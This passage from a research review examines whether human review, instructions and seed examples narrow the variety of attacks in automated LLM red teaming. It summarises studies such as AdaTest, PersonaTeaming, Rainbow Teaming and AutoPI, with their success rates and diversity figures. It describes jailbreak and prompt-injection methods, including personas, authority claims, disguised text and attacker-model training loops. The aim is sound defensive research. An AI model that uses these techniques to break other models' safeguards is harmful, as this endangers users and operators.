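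It is also unclear how closely typical wording corresponds to familiar attacks. An attacker model can put a new trick in smooth, ordinary prose, or write a standard role-play prompt so badly that a base model would be unlikely to predict it. Between those two, typicality bias would favor the new trick. However, Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality matters most when several responses are equally good. Reviewers who read attacks before the attacks are run may often be in that position, because they have little evidence of which will work.

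Research proposals are a closer match in one respect, because evaluators must judge an idea before anyone has tried it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease to 142 researchers, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

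The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, the applicant's record and features of the text. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues think that evaluators misread ideas outside what they know, but they could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

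Without the adjustments, the gap was only 0.25 points and could have been due to chance. The adjusted figure is better evidence of bias because it compares otherwise similar proposals. But the raw scores determined the winners, and a gap that small would hardly have changed the mix of novel and conventional winners. The same could happen in red teaming, where reviewers might undervalue unusual attacks but still keep many of them because they are better in other ways.

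Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, probably because they could see more of the flaws. The difference between the closest and most distant proposals was about a point. Experienced red teamers might likewise be hardest on the kinds of attack they know best, which would work against narrowing.

The bias may also disappear once evaluators have results to look at. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied more than 27,000 papers submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The average acceptance rate was 32%. The rate for the most novel fifth of papers was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth, and the rate for the most conventional fifth was 19.9 points higher than for the least conventional fifth. A paper that placed an unusual idea in a familiar setting could score highly on both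 measures, because the researchers measured novelty by a paper's most unusual combinations of cited journals and conventionality by its typical ones.

Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that funders judge uncertain ideas while journals judge nearly complete projects. By analogy, reviewers would be more likely to penalize an unfamiliar attack before it runs than afterwards, when they can see the target's response. They would also be more likely to accept an attack with one new element in an otherwise ordinary message than one that is strange throughout. These predictions come from the behavior of scientists who spent far longer on each decision than someone with 30 seconds per attack and were not trying to break anything.

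### When accepted attacks shape the next batch

Even a modest bias can have a large effect if accepted attacks become examples or rewards for the attacker model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed a similar loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A model generates several candidates, a person picks one, and the next version of the model trains on the picks. The person is more likely to pick a candidate x with a higher reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. When there are many candidates, each round multiplies a candidate's probability by e^r(x) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the selection model above, applied repeatedly, with e^r(x) in place of a(x).

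They proved that a model trained only on the picks eventually produces only the highest-reward candidates. The average reward rises fastest while candidates still differ widely in reward, and those differences eventually vanish. The proof assumes that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly, so real attacker models will follow this pattern only roughly. Their experiments used simple artificial data and small images rather than text.

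If each new batch in the worked example has exactly the mix that reviewers kept from the last one, the two rare families together account for 100 of the first 1,000 proposals, about 20 of the next 1,000, then four, then fewer than one. By the fourth batch, even an unbiased reviewer would have almost nothing unusual to accept. The milder acceptance rates based on typicality bias produce the same decline more slowly, with 12 unusual attacks left in the sixth batch.

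If only successful attacks go back to the attacker model, a family's share depends on its acceptance rate multiplied by its success rate. In the example, the high success rates of the rare families make up for most of the reviewers' bias, and the effective number of families rises from 2.34 to 2.54 after one round. Without review, it would rise to 3.58. Removing the reviewers doesn't by itself prevent mode collapse, though, because the loop still keeps favoring whichever family has the highest score. That family is mixing languages if reviewers filter the attacks, and claiming the task is already done if they don't.

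Typicality bias has a similar effect if reviewers' preferences train the attacker model directly. Zhang and colleagues show that, among equally good responses, a standard form of this training raises each response's original probability to a power γ greater than 1 and rescales the results. If each family is treated as a single response, γ = 2 would square the four shares and cut the effective number to 1.40. The value of γ for a real system can't be read from the HelpSteer results, partly because they measure typicality per word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. Further training also does not always narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples could leave them either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

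Using several reviewers with different tastes may not be enough to stop the drift. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extended the analysis to raters who disagree and judge inconsistently, and found that the average reward still rises with each round. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes deliberately alternating between conflicting preferences from one round of training to the next.

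Training partly on the original mix also limits the damage. Ferbach and colleagues proved that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of that mix, although the average reward still rises above its starting level. If half of the training examples always came from the attacker model's first, unreviewed batch, the two rare families could not fall below 5% of the proposals, or 50 attacks per 1,000. Reviewers who accept only 5% or 10% of those attacks would still approve just a few each time.

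## Has human review been seen to narrow the attacks?

There are signs that human review has narrowed the attacks, but none of the studies cited here measured the loss. Some people who build red-teaming datasets say they dropped whole kinds of harm on their own judgment. But in experiments with tools that suggest tests for a person to choose from, users found more failures than they did unaided, and the failures were often more varied. Those experiments compared people with and without a machine's suggestions, so they don't show what is lost when people filter a machine's output.

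### What dataset makers leave out

The most direct accounts come from the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed. In the clearest case of selection by plausibility, one team kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people in the United States. This rule would probably exclude a stigma common elsewhere but unfamiliar to Americans, even if a model readily repeats the prejudice. The rule could still be sensible if the team only wanted to know how a model treats American users, because a foreign stigma would then be invalid for that purpose. The paper gives no count of the dropped stigmas and does not report that anyone tried them on a model.

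The practitioner who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench over their labels objected to their validity, and he may well have been right. He and another interviewee said it is hard to judge whether a model violates copyright when it answers a request for Ed Sheeran's lyrics. But removing all 100 prompts also removes any clear cases among them, and a model could fail those cases without affecting its score on the remaining prompts.

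Other practitioners made similar choices without rejecting anything as wrong. One sampled mostly requests for illegal advice, which he considered the most important and straightforward harm, and thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Another struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking weed were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research. Two reviewers with the same instructions could easily disagree about such a prompt, so whether it stayed would depend on who reviewed it.

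Some practitioners left part of the selection to software. One used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in existing conversations, then kept only those whose responses Llama Guard classified as harmful. The dataset would therefore have excluded any prompt whose harmful response Llama Guard missed. Another described security researchers who have language models check whether jailbreak prompts are readable, coherent and relevant to their context. This check would reject a garbled prompt even if it worked.

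Teams also inherit these choices when they reuse a dataset. Ten of the 22 practitioners reused existing datasets, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners rarely challenged a definition of harm once a dataset contained it. Reused datasets can also be repetitive. One interviewee said that BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, lists more than 100 harmful actions but that most of its sentences reword the same ones. Another had a similar complaint about the AdvBench benchmark. A team that accepts every prompt from such a source can end up with a narrow test set even if it filters nothing itself.

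The interviews cover a small part of the field. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, all had a background in computer science, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. Nineteen worked on single prompts rather than longer conversations. None had worked with specialists from outside computer science on red teaming. The researchers also excluded projects on code generation and security exploits, so the interviews provide little evidence about how people select prompt injections for AI agents. A company team that includes chemists or lawyers might recognize threats that these practitioners would dismiss, or might dismiss different ones.

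People may also remember their choices as more orderly than they were. The interviewers tried to limit this by asking about datasets and papers the participants had already published. The accounts are therefore fairly good evidence that people exclude material based on personal judgment, but they cannot show how often the excluded prompts would have exposed real failures.

### When a model suggests tests and a person selects them

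Most quantitative results from experiments with interactive testing tools are encouraging. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced one such tool, AdaTest. In each round, GPT-3 typically takes seven existing tests on a topic and generates between 25 and 150 new ones. The tool runs them all on the target model, sorts them by how badly the model fails, and shows the user the top few. The user accepts those that are valid and on topic, and GPT-3 uses the accepted tests to generate its next suggestions.

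Ten people with experience in machine learning looked for failures in a commercial sentiment classifier and in GPT-2, an early language model. They used AdaTest and CheckList, a tool for writing tests from templates, in random order, and each task lasted eight minutes. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, even after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates.

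In a second experiment, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation system would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every statement themselves. They always worked without AdaTest first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

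The suggestions also widened what people tried. One bilingual speaker spent 20 minutes looking for gender errors in a commercial translation system, partly with AdaTest and partly without it. Without it, the speaker combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about family members and professions, and found four errors. With AdaTest, the speaker used 30 subjects and 27 predicates and found 32 errors. Another trial involved a team that had already extensively tested its product, which picked out tasks from emails and meeting notes. Two team members spent an hour with AdaTest and found failures on topics the team had never thought to test.

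These results count against the idea that a person in the loop must narrow the search. But each experiment compared people who had suggestions with people who didn't. If nobody had chosen among GPT-3's suggestions, the search might have been even broader, or the test set might have filled with invalid examples. None of the experiments included a condition without human selection, so they can't show which would have happened.

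One sequence from the study shows how selection steers a search. A user kept accepting variations on a single idea, a polite complaint about food, that came closer to fooling the classifier. The classifier's confidence that the complaint was positive rose from 0 for the first sentence to 0.28, then 0.60, then 0.94, so a test it had passed became one it clearly failed. Each acceptance also gave GPT-3 another example of the same idea to imitate. This is an efficient way to investigate one weakness thoroughly, but the user has to change topic deliberately to find others.

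The political experiment also tested how well people judge what is plausible for someone else. Half of the 24 participants called themselves progressive and half conservative. They had to find statements that they would feel comfortable posting online, and then statements that the other side would feel comfortable posting. The researchers asked other people whether they could see themselves posting the statements attributed to their own side. These people said yes about twice as often when the participant who found the statement shared their politics.

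A reviewer who asks "would a real user write this?" is making the same kind of guess, often about people they have little in common with. The experiment detected only one of two possible mistakes, accepting statements that the group in question would not make. It did not check for the second, passing over realistic statements because they seemed wrong for the other side. The same ignorance could plausibly cause both mistakes.

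### Surprise and confirmation bias in AdaTest++

A later version of the tool, AdaTest++, gave users more control over what the model suggested. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, added a box for requests in ordinary language, reusable templates for those requests, and a map of the topics covered so far. They watched six industry practitioners use AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three tested a sentiment classifier for bias about people's identities, and three tested a question-answering bot based on GPT-3.

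Together, the six users found failures on 26 topics. The model suggested 80% of the failures in the sentiment task and 64% in the question-answering task, and users wrote the rest. Users mostly began with questions from their own lives. One, who had a child's mathematics textbook nearby, started with simple sums. As the session went on, users increasingly took new directions from suggestions that had produced an unexpected answer. For example, one user noticed the bot restating a question as its answer and opened a new topic to collect more cases. The two users who created the most topics relied heavily on the model's suggestions.

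So people do not always discard what surprises them. But users of this tool saw the target's response before deciding whether to keep a test, and the study gives no evidence that the six practitioners would have picked the same suggestions without seeing those responses.

Users also selected tests and results that suited what they already believed. Two who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the sums it got right. Another looked for bias against Mormons by asking only for biased sentences about them, not neutral ones. Rastogi and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The users did not miss any successful attacks by ignoring these tests, since the target had passed them. But ignoring them made it harder to tell exactly what the bot was failing at. If a bot fails on long sums and passes short ones, someone who saw only the failures might conclude that it cannot add.

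The starting categories may also have mattered. Users in the sentiment task received 13 ready-made topics, such as age and religion, and did little open exploration. They created an average of 3.3 topics or subtopics, compared with 5.6 for those testing the bot, who received no list. This is weak evidence because each task had only three people and the two targets were quite different, but it is consistent with the dataset makers' account of a habit of inheriting categories.

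Bartolo and colleagues tested machine suggestions on a larger scale, in twenty experimental settings. Crowdworkers wrote questions about a passage of text, and in some settings they tried to fool a question-answering model. The suggestions made the work over 30% faster and raised the rate at which questions fooled the model more than fivefold. The main results report how often workers asked for suggestions, but not which ones they rejected or whether the accepted ones were less varied than the rest.

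All of these tools date from an earlier generation of models. GPT-3 wrote many invalid tests, so human reviewers had plenty to remove. Current attacker models write more fluently, which probably reduces the benefit of human review and could also make bad attacks harder to spot.

### What practitioners do with odd suggestions

The PersonaTeaming study by Deng and colleagues used newer models and was closer to current red teaming. In one part, the system ran automatically and nobody selected individual attacks. In the other, people worked with the system. The automated part started from RainbowPlus, an existing method that rewrites harmful requests according to a risk category and a style of attack. The researchers added personas, writing some themselves and having a model generate others to suit each prompt. The table shows averages over six target models. The success rate is the share of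 attacks that worked, and a higher diversity score means the prompts shared fewer words.

| Persona | Source | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus alone) | – | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | Researchers | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | Researchers | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | Researchers | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | Researchers | 13.3% | 0.633 |
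| Various red-teaming experts | Model | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Various ordinary users | Model | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The two expert personas written by the researchers raised the success rate but lowered diversity, while the model-generated experts raised both. This does not prove that human choices narrow the attacks, because each hand-written persona was applied to every prompt in its run, while the generator could switch to a new persona whenever that seemed to suit a prompt better. Using one persona throughout makes the prompts repetitive whoever wrote it, and Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to wording that all of its prompts share. A fair test would compare many hand-written personas with many generated ones. The word-based diversity score can also miss repeated ideas, and the success rates depend on GPT-4o's grading of its own attacks.

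In the second part, 11 industry practitioners spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 using preset categories and 30 working with personas. They found even unrealistic prompts useful but seldom used a suggestion unchanged. One read a suggestion about using a persona's technical skill, built the request around professional urgency instead, and got past the target's defenses. Another compared the process to brainstorming ideas for cocktails, where you don't have to follow any one suggestion strictly.

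An odd attack can therefore be useful even if nobody would run it. A pipeline that only lets reviewers accept or reject attacks would record it as a failure and lose any better attack it might have inspired. But editing can also make a strange attack more familiar. Deng and colleagues did not measure how much more or less familiar the edits made each prompt, so their study cannot show which effect was larger.

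Participants also held back when the writing felt personal. Ten of the 11 wrote at least one persona based on themselves, and participants were more reluctant to escalate harmful content in the first person than when they wrote about an invented character. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," one said. This reluctance is unrelated to whether an attack is valid or looks likely to work. A reviewer who finds an attack distasteful might avoid it out of similar discomfort, perhaps while describing it as unrealistic.

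Participants who edited the generated prompts more tended to have more successful attacks (correlation 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.94). The number of personas a participant wrote correlated negatively with success (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that refining prompts is a better use of time than inventing more personas.

That may be right, but there are simpler explanations. Each edited prompt is another attempt, and more attempts bring more successes even if the editing itself adds nothing. Skilled or encouraged participants may also have edited more because they were making progress. Every participant took between 15 and 21 actions, so working on personas left fewer actions for editing, which could produce the negative correlation. The count of successes is also not entirely clear, because the paper lists one participant as having none but elsewhere describes that participant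 jailbreaking the target. With only 11 people, one such case could shift the result noticeably.

Every participant also did the sessions in the same order. Before the persona session, they had practiced for 20 minutes and seen a list of attack styles. The persona session was also three times as long as either earlier session. Any improvement over the first session could come from practice or extra time as much as from the machine's suggestions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the ordering problem and treat their numbers as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

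### A person and a machine rank the same ideas

None of these experiments had a person and a machine select from the same pool. The closest evidence for that comparison comes from outside red teaming. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate proposals for research on language models. The model ranked the proposals to pick one set of 49, and the paper's first author ranked them to pick another. The two sets had only 17 proposals in common. Researchers in the field then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

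| Average score | Model's ranking | Person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The person's selection scored slightly higher on novelty than the model's, though it should have scored lower if people favor the familiar more than models do. The gap is small enough to be chance, and the order reverses in another of the paper's analyses, which compared the scores each reviewer gave to machine-generated and human-written ideas. There, the machine-generated ideas led on novelty by 0.94 points when the model ranked them and by 0.86 when the person did. The safest reading is that the person's ranking neither helped nor harmed novelty by much.

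The least novel idea in the model's selection had an average novelty score of 1.5, compared with 3.0 in the person's. The most novel idea in each selection scored 8.33. This suggests that the person removed stale ideas and kept fresh ones, though it depends on a handful of proposals.

The reviewers' own scores also show little sign of a preference for conventional ideas. Across all the ideas, including those written by people, the overall score correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10). In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, by contrast, medical researchers gave the most novel proposals lower scores when other features were held equal. Both findings can be true, because the studies measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted unusual pairs of keywords, while Si and colleagues asked reviewers how novel an idea seemed. A reviewer who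 dislikes an unfamiliar idea may call it confused rather than novel, and the reviewers' novelty ratings would then not reveal the penalty.

The experiment has limits as a guide to red teaming. The person who ranked the ideas had helped design a study of novelty and was highly alert to it, unlike a reviewer with a queue of attacks to clear. The scores were also noisy. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas belonged near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nor does a high average novelty score mean that a set of ideas is diverse, because 49 ideas could all be new to the field and still resemble one another.

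By far the largest reduction came before either ranking. The model generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, and a filter removed any that were too similar to an earlier one. Only about 200 remained, so the model's own lack of variety limited what any reviewer could select.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies cited here ran both the attacks reviewers accepted and those they rejected and compared the results, so the selective labels problem remains.

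AdaTest came closest, because it ran every suggestion on the target before the user saw it and so produced responses even to the tests that the user rejected. Ribeiro and Lundberg do not report those responses. Even with them, someone would have to check the rejected tests again, ideally without knowing that a first reviewer had turned them down, because a suggested test can be wrong about what the target should do. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 proposed that the sentence "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative. The classifier called it negative and so "failed" the test, which the user correctly ignored.

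A red team could do this with modest effort. Suppose that 2.5% of accepted attacks and 4.5% of rejected ones would succeed, roughly the rates in the invented example of four attack families. Running about 1,300 randomly chosen attacks from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The runs would produce around 90 real successes, which people could check in about 45 minutes at 30 seconds each. Any attacks the judge flagged by mistake would add to that time. Learning which attack families the reviewers undervalue would take a larger sample, because the rarest families would contribute only a few attacks each.

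## Do people narrow the search before any attack is written?

A pipeline without reviewers still depends on the people who write the attacker model's instructions, choose what it should try and supply the first examples. These choices can exclude an attack more thoroughly than a reviewer can, because the team can later run a rejected attack as a check but can't run one that was never written. But they can also widen the search, since a list of techniques may lead the attacker model to try attacks it would otherwise miss. There is evidence for both effects.

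### How instructions change the results

Feffer and colleagues tested whether red teaming has a framing effect, in which people respond differently when the same problem is worded differently. After reviewing earlier instructions, they ran an experiment in which they changed the instructions but kept the attacker model and attack method the same.

The researchers started with five sets of instructions written for human red teamers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set for three areas of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) and three levels of precision, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the least precise instructions named physical harm in general, the next level named loss of life, and the most precise also included a request for a particular poison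 recipe as an example.

The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them with PAIR, an existing method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the target's responses. Across five target models, this produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the responses. No human red teamers took part, so the experiment only shows how instructions affect a simulated attacker.

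| Property of the instructions | Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision about the harm | Broad area | 18.3% |
| | Narrower area | 16.1% |
| | Narrower area plus a specific example | 17.3% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Examples | Included | 21.7% |
| | Not included | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | Included | 15.1% |
| | Not included | 18.7% |

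The effect of precision depended on the harm. The success rate for autonomy fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the most precise, and the rate for physical harm fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% with the middle level of precision, then rose to 22.7% with the most precise instructions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a heavily guarded topic triggers refusals. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9% with the broad instructions and about 5% with the other two.

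However, the levels differ in subject as well as precision. In the autonomy area, the broad instructions were about people's control over their own decisions, the narrower ones were about intellectual property, and the most precise asked for a long passage from a particular novel. The change in subject could explain the change in success rate.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because the researchers did not add or remove them. Two of the five original sets of instructions contained examples and two contained definitions, so each comparison is between two sets and three others that also differ in tone, audience and purpose. Thousands of responses make the percentages precise, but there are still only five sets to compare.

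This problem appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model as the attacker. In their main statistical test, neither examples nor definitions had a significant effect (p = 0.083 and 0.182) until they removed the term that accounted for other differences between the five sets. They removed it because it overlapped too much with the two properties. The same overlap prevents the experiment from separating the effect of examples from that of everything else in the instructions.

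Length had the strongest statistical association with success across the five main targets, but again the researchers only recorded length. When the frontier model was the target, length had no clear association with success (p = 0.33).

Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the area of harm multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by about 1.31. Those changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests. This conclusion applies to their five targets, which all have openly available weights and were similarly vulnerable. When they added the frontier model as a sixth target, the estimated effect of a typical change of target rose from multiplying the odds by about 1.31 to multiplying them by about 5.7.

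None of these results show whether the attacks became less varied, but Feffer and colleagues compare a few attacks side by side. For the same target, area of harm and level of precision, an attack based on Gray Swan's instructions cast the target as a forum moderator, while one based on Anthropic's cast it as a therapist. This suggests that the style of the instructions carries over into the attacks, but the researchers chose these pairs as illustrations and did not count the attack families each version produced.

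Their samples also show what can happen when nobody reviews the attacks. After receiving instructions about copyright, the attacker model asked for the first stanza of "The Raven", which has long been out of copyright, and in another case asked how to make an illegal drug. One draft asked for an explanation of climate change. These were unrefined first drafts, but a reviewer would have been right to reject them as invalid. Some instructions may therefore have had low success rates because the attacker model misunderstood them more often.

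### A grid that people fill in beforehand

Instructions leave the attacker model some freedom. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a stricter method, in which people define a grid and the pipeline tries to fill it. The grid combines ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and the method improves them in a loop:

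1. It picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to fill, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. The attacker model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, then its attack style.
3. A filter discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target responds, and a judge compares the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt that led to the more harmful response gets the cell.

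After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against two Llama models, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are old, small models by current standards, but later methods such as RainbowPlus still use the grid.

The grid can widen the search. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell in advance partly because the attacker model might otherwise neglect entire categories. They compared their method, Rainbow Teaming, with PAIR on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, using the same attacker model for both. Rainbow Teaming's prompts were less repetitive, with a self-BLEU of 0.51 versus 0.74 for PAIR. According to Llama Guard, the target complied with 41 of the requests under Rainbow Teaming and 11 under PAIR. A stricter judge counted seven for Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR.

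But the grid cannot show that a row or column is missing. If the target is vulnerable to an eleventh attack style that nobody listed, testers could fill every cell with a successful attack and still miss that weakness. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are fixed in advance and suggest that future versions could discover them automatically.

The attacker model could still produce an attack in the eleventh style by accident while trying to fill another cell. The pipeline does not classify finished prompts, so it would file the attack under the requested style. If the attack worked well, it would stay in the grid under the wrong label until a human reviewer read it. The reviewer could then add to the variety of attacks the team knows about.

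A full grid can also contain less variety than it seems to. When the researchers switched off the filter for similar wording, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, which is higher when prompts are more alike, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The categories overlap, so nearly the same prompt could fill several cells, and counting filled cells would not have revealed the change.

Testing a model with the grid it was trained on raises a similar problem. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse attacks from 12 filled grids, then tested it on 300 attacks from three others. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, but it reached 39% when they ran the method again on the retrained model. Both tests used the same risk categories and attack styles, so the 0.3% figure was misleading even for weaknesses that people had already named. The retrained model also resisted PAIR's attacks,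 whose success rate fell from 14% to zero, so the training helped against at least one other method.

AART, a method that Radharapu and colleagues published in 2023, also depends on dimensions that people define, such as types of harmful content, regions of the world and uses of the product. A language model then writes the test prompts. This gives a team a clear way to ask for variety, but only along the chosen dimensions. If nobody includes conversation length, for example, the prompts could cover every listed region and still all be single messages. Dataset makers also tend to reuse existing categories of harm, so one team's omission can spread to others. Rewarding the attacker model for diversity avoids the need for such a list, but someone still has to decide how to measure diversity.

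### Reporting the range of techniques

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, report the range of successful techniques alongside the success rate. Their method, AutoPI, writes prompt injections using PIAtlas, their own list of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In each test scenario, the attacker model tries one injection per sub-technique. It then rewrites each failed injection up to three times, using a judge's description of what went wrong, and the search stops at the first success.

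A technique counts as covered if at least one injection that uses it succeeds in any scenario. A language model labels the techniques in each injection three times from its text, without seeing which method wrote it, and a label normally needs two of the three votes. Labeling from the text avoids a problem in Rainbow Teaming, which files an attack under the style that the pipeline requested.

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three methods built mainly to maximize attack success. PIMiner collects useful strategies beforehand, Climbing the Hill trains an attacker model on increasingly difficult targets, and AutoDojo refines attacks with a language model. The table gives results for an assistant based on Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving banking, travel and office work. The table leaves out AutoDojo, which covered 21 techniques but does not support the hardest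 group of tasks.

| Method | Techniques covered, out of 34 | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying the whole list | 31 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, refining one human-written attack | 20 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 65.4% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 87.4% |

The methods had between 100 and 601 attempts per scenario, and the cost per attempt varied widely, so their success rates don't rank them fairly. Still, the method with the highest success rate was far from the most varied. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful injections claimed some kind of authority.

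AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it searches the same list that the researchers use to measure coverage. When they compared 98 successes from each method, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller gap than in the table. They also measured the distance between embeddings, which does not depend on the list. Across all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI on one embedding model and beat it on the other. AutoPI led on both only when the researchers excluded scenarios that a standard human-written attack could already break. Searching the list therefore probably added variety, but less than the difference between 31 and 22 suggests.

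The rival methods also succeeded with the three techniques that AutoPI missed: fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal. Their results exposed gaps in AutoPI's coverage of the list, but the score does not account for techniques that the list leaves out. If researchers later added ten techniques that none of AutoPI's existing successes used, its coverage would fall from 91% to 70% without any change in the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the total will grow as people catalog more techniques.

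Damianakis and Psounis also shaped the search by putting the techniques they thought most likely to work near the start and most methods of disguising text near the end. Because the search stops at the first success, later techniques have fewer chances to be credited with one. AutoPI requests only one sub-technique at a time, although the typical human-written attack in their collection combines three techniques.

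Even so, a long list may be much better than the tests people usually run. Damianakis and Psounis report that the benchmarks commonly used to test defenses for AI agents cover only two to four of the six PIAtlas classes. Attackers facing a live defense relied much more on disguised text, social pressure and imitation of trusted sources than the attacks in those benchmarks do.

### Starting from human examples

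The second row of the AutoPI table gives the most direct evidence that a human starting point can narrow a search. It reports a version in which the attacker model started with AgentDojo's standard attack and kept rewriting it. After 529 attempts per scenario, the model had succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios, compared with 42.9% when it worked through the whole list. But it covered only 20 techniques instead of 31, and 99% of its successes kept at least one technique from the original attack. It had found all 20 by the hundredth attempt, while the version that used the list had found 24 by then and later found seven more.

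Rewriting a human-written example loses its higher success rate when the example is weaker. On another benchmark, IPI Arena, the same human-written attack failed in all 41 scenarios. Rewriting it eventually succeeded in 12, while working through the list succeeded in 14. The difference is small, but a team that starts from a poor example could end up with attacks that are both less varied and less successful. Both methods relied on people, one for a single example and the other for a long list, so the comparison does not show what an attacker model would find with neither.

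Some indirect evidence from another task suggests that human ideas do not always help. In 2026, the Anthropic Fellows program reported that starting ideas from people did not improve the performance of automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that research how to make AI systems behave as intended. However, a research agent can do well with one good idea, while a red team needs many different ones, so the result is weak evidence about variety.

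Seed2Harvest, which Quaye and colleagues introduced in 2025 to test image generators, uses a language model to expand a set of attacks written by people. Its results show how hard it can be to tell variety from repetition. The number of geographic locations in the prompts rose from 58 to 535, and Shannon entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48. If the entropy refers to locations and is in bits, as the size of the figures suggests, the effective number of locations rose from about 39 to 179, which is a large increase but smaller than the increase in the raw count.

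The expanded prompts also preserved the attack patterns of the human originals. Whether the expansion widens coverage depends on the failures the team is looking for. If an image generator produces an offensive stereotype of one country but not another, new locations can expose new failures. But if the weakness lies in how a prompt hides a harmful request, moving the same trick to 500 places mostly repeats one test. The number of locations does not show which case applies. To find out, a team could label the successful prompts by technique before and after the expansion, as Damianakis and Psounis do for prompt injections, and check whether the new locations produce failures that the old ones did not.

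## Do attacker models stay diverse without human selection?

An attacker model trained only to succeed usually ends up repeating a few kinds of attack, even if nobody reviews its output. Rewards for variety reduce this narrowing, but attacker models often earn them without producing new ideas. Even without human reviewers, some attacker models refuse to write certain attacks, and automatic judges and filters favor some attacks over others.

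### Why rewarding success narrows the attacks

Many recent pipelines train the attacker model by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. With success as the only reward, one training step works like this:

1. The attacker model writes a group of attacks, say 16, for the same harmful goal.
2. The target responds to each attack, and the judge scores it 1 for success or 0 for failure.
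3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.
4. Training makes the attacks with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

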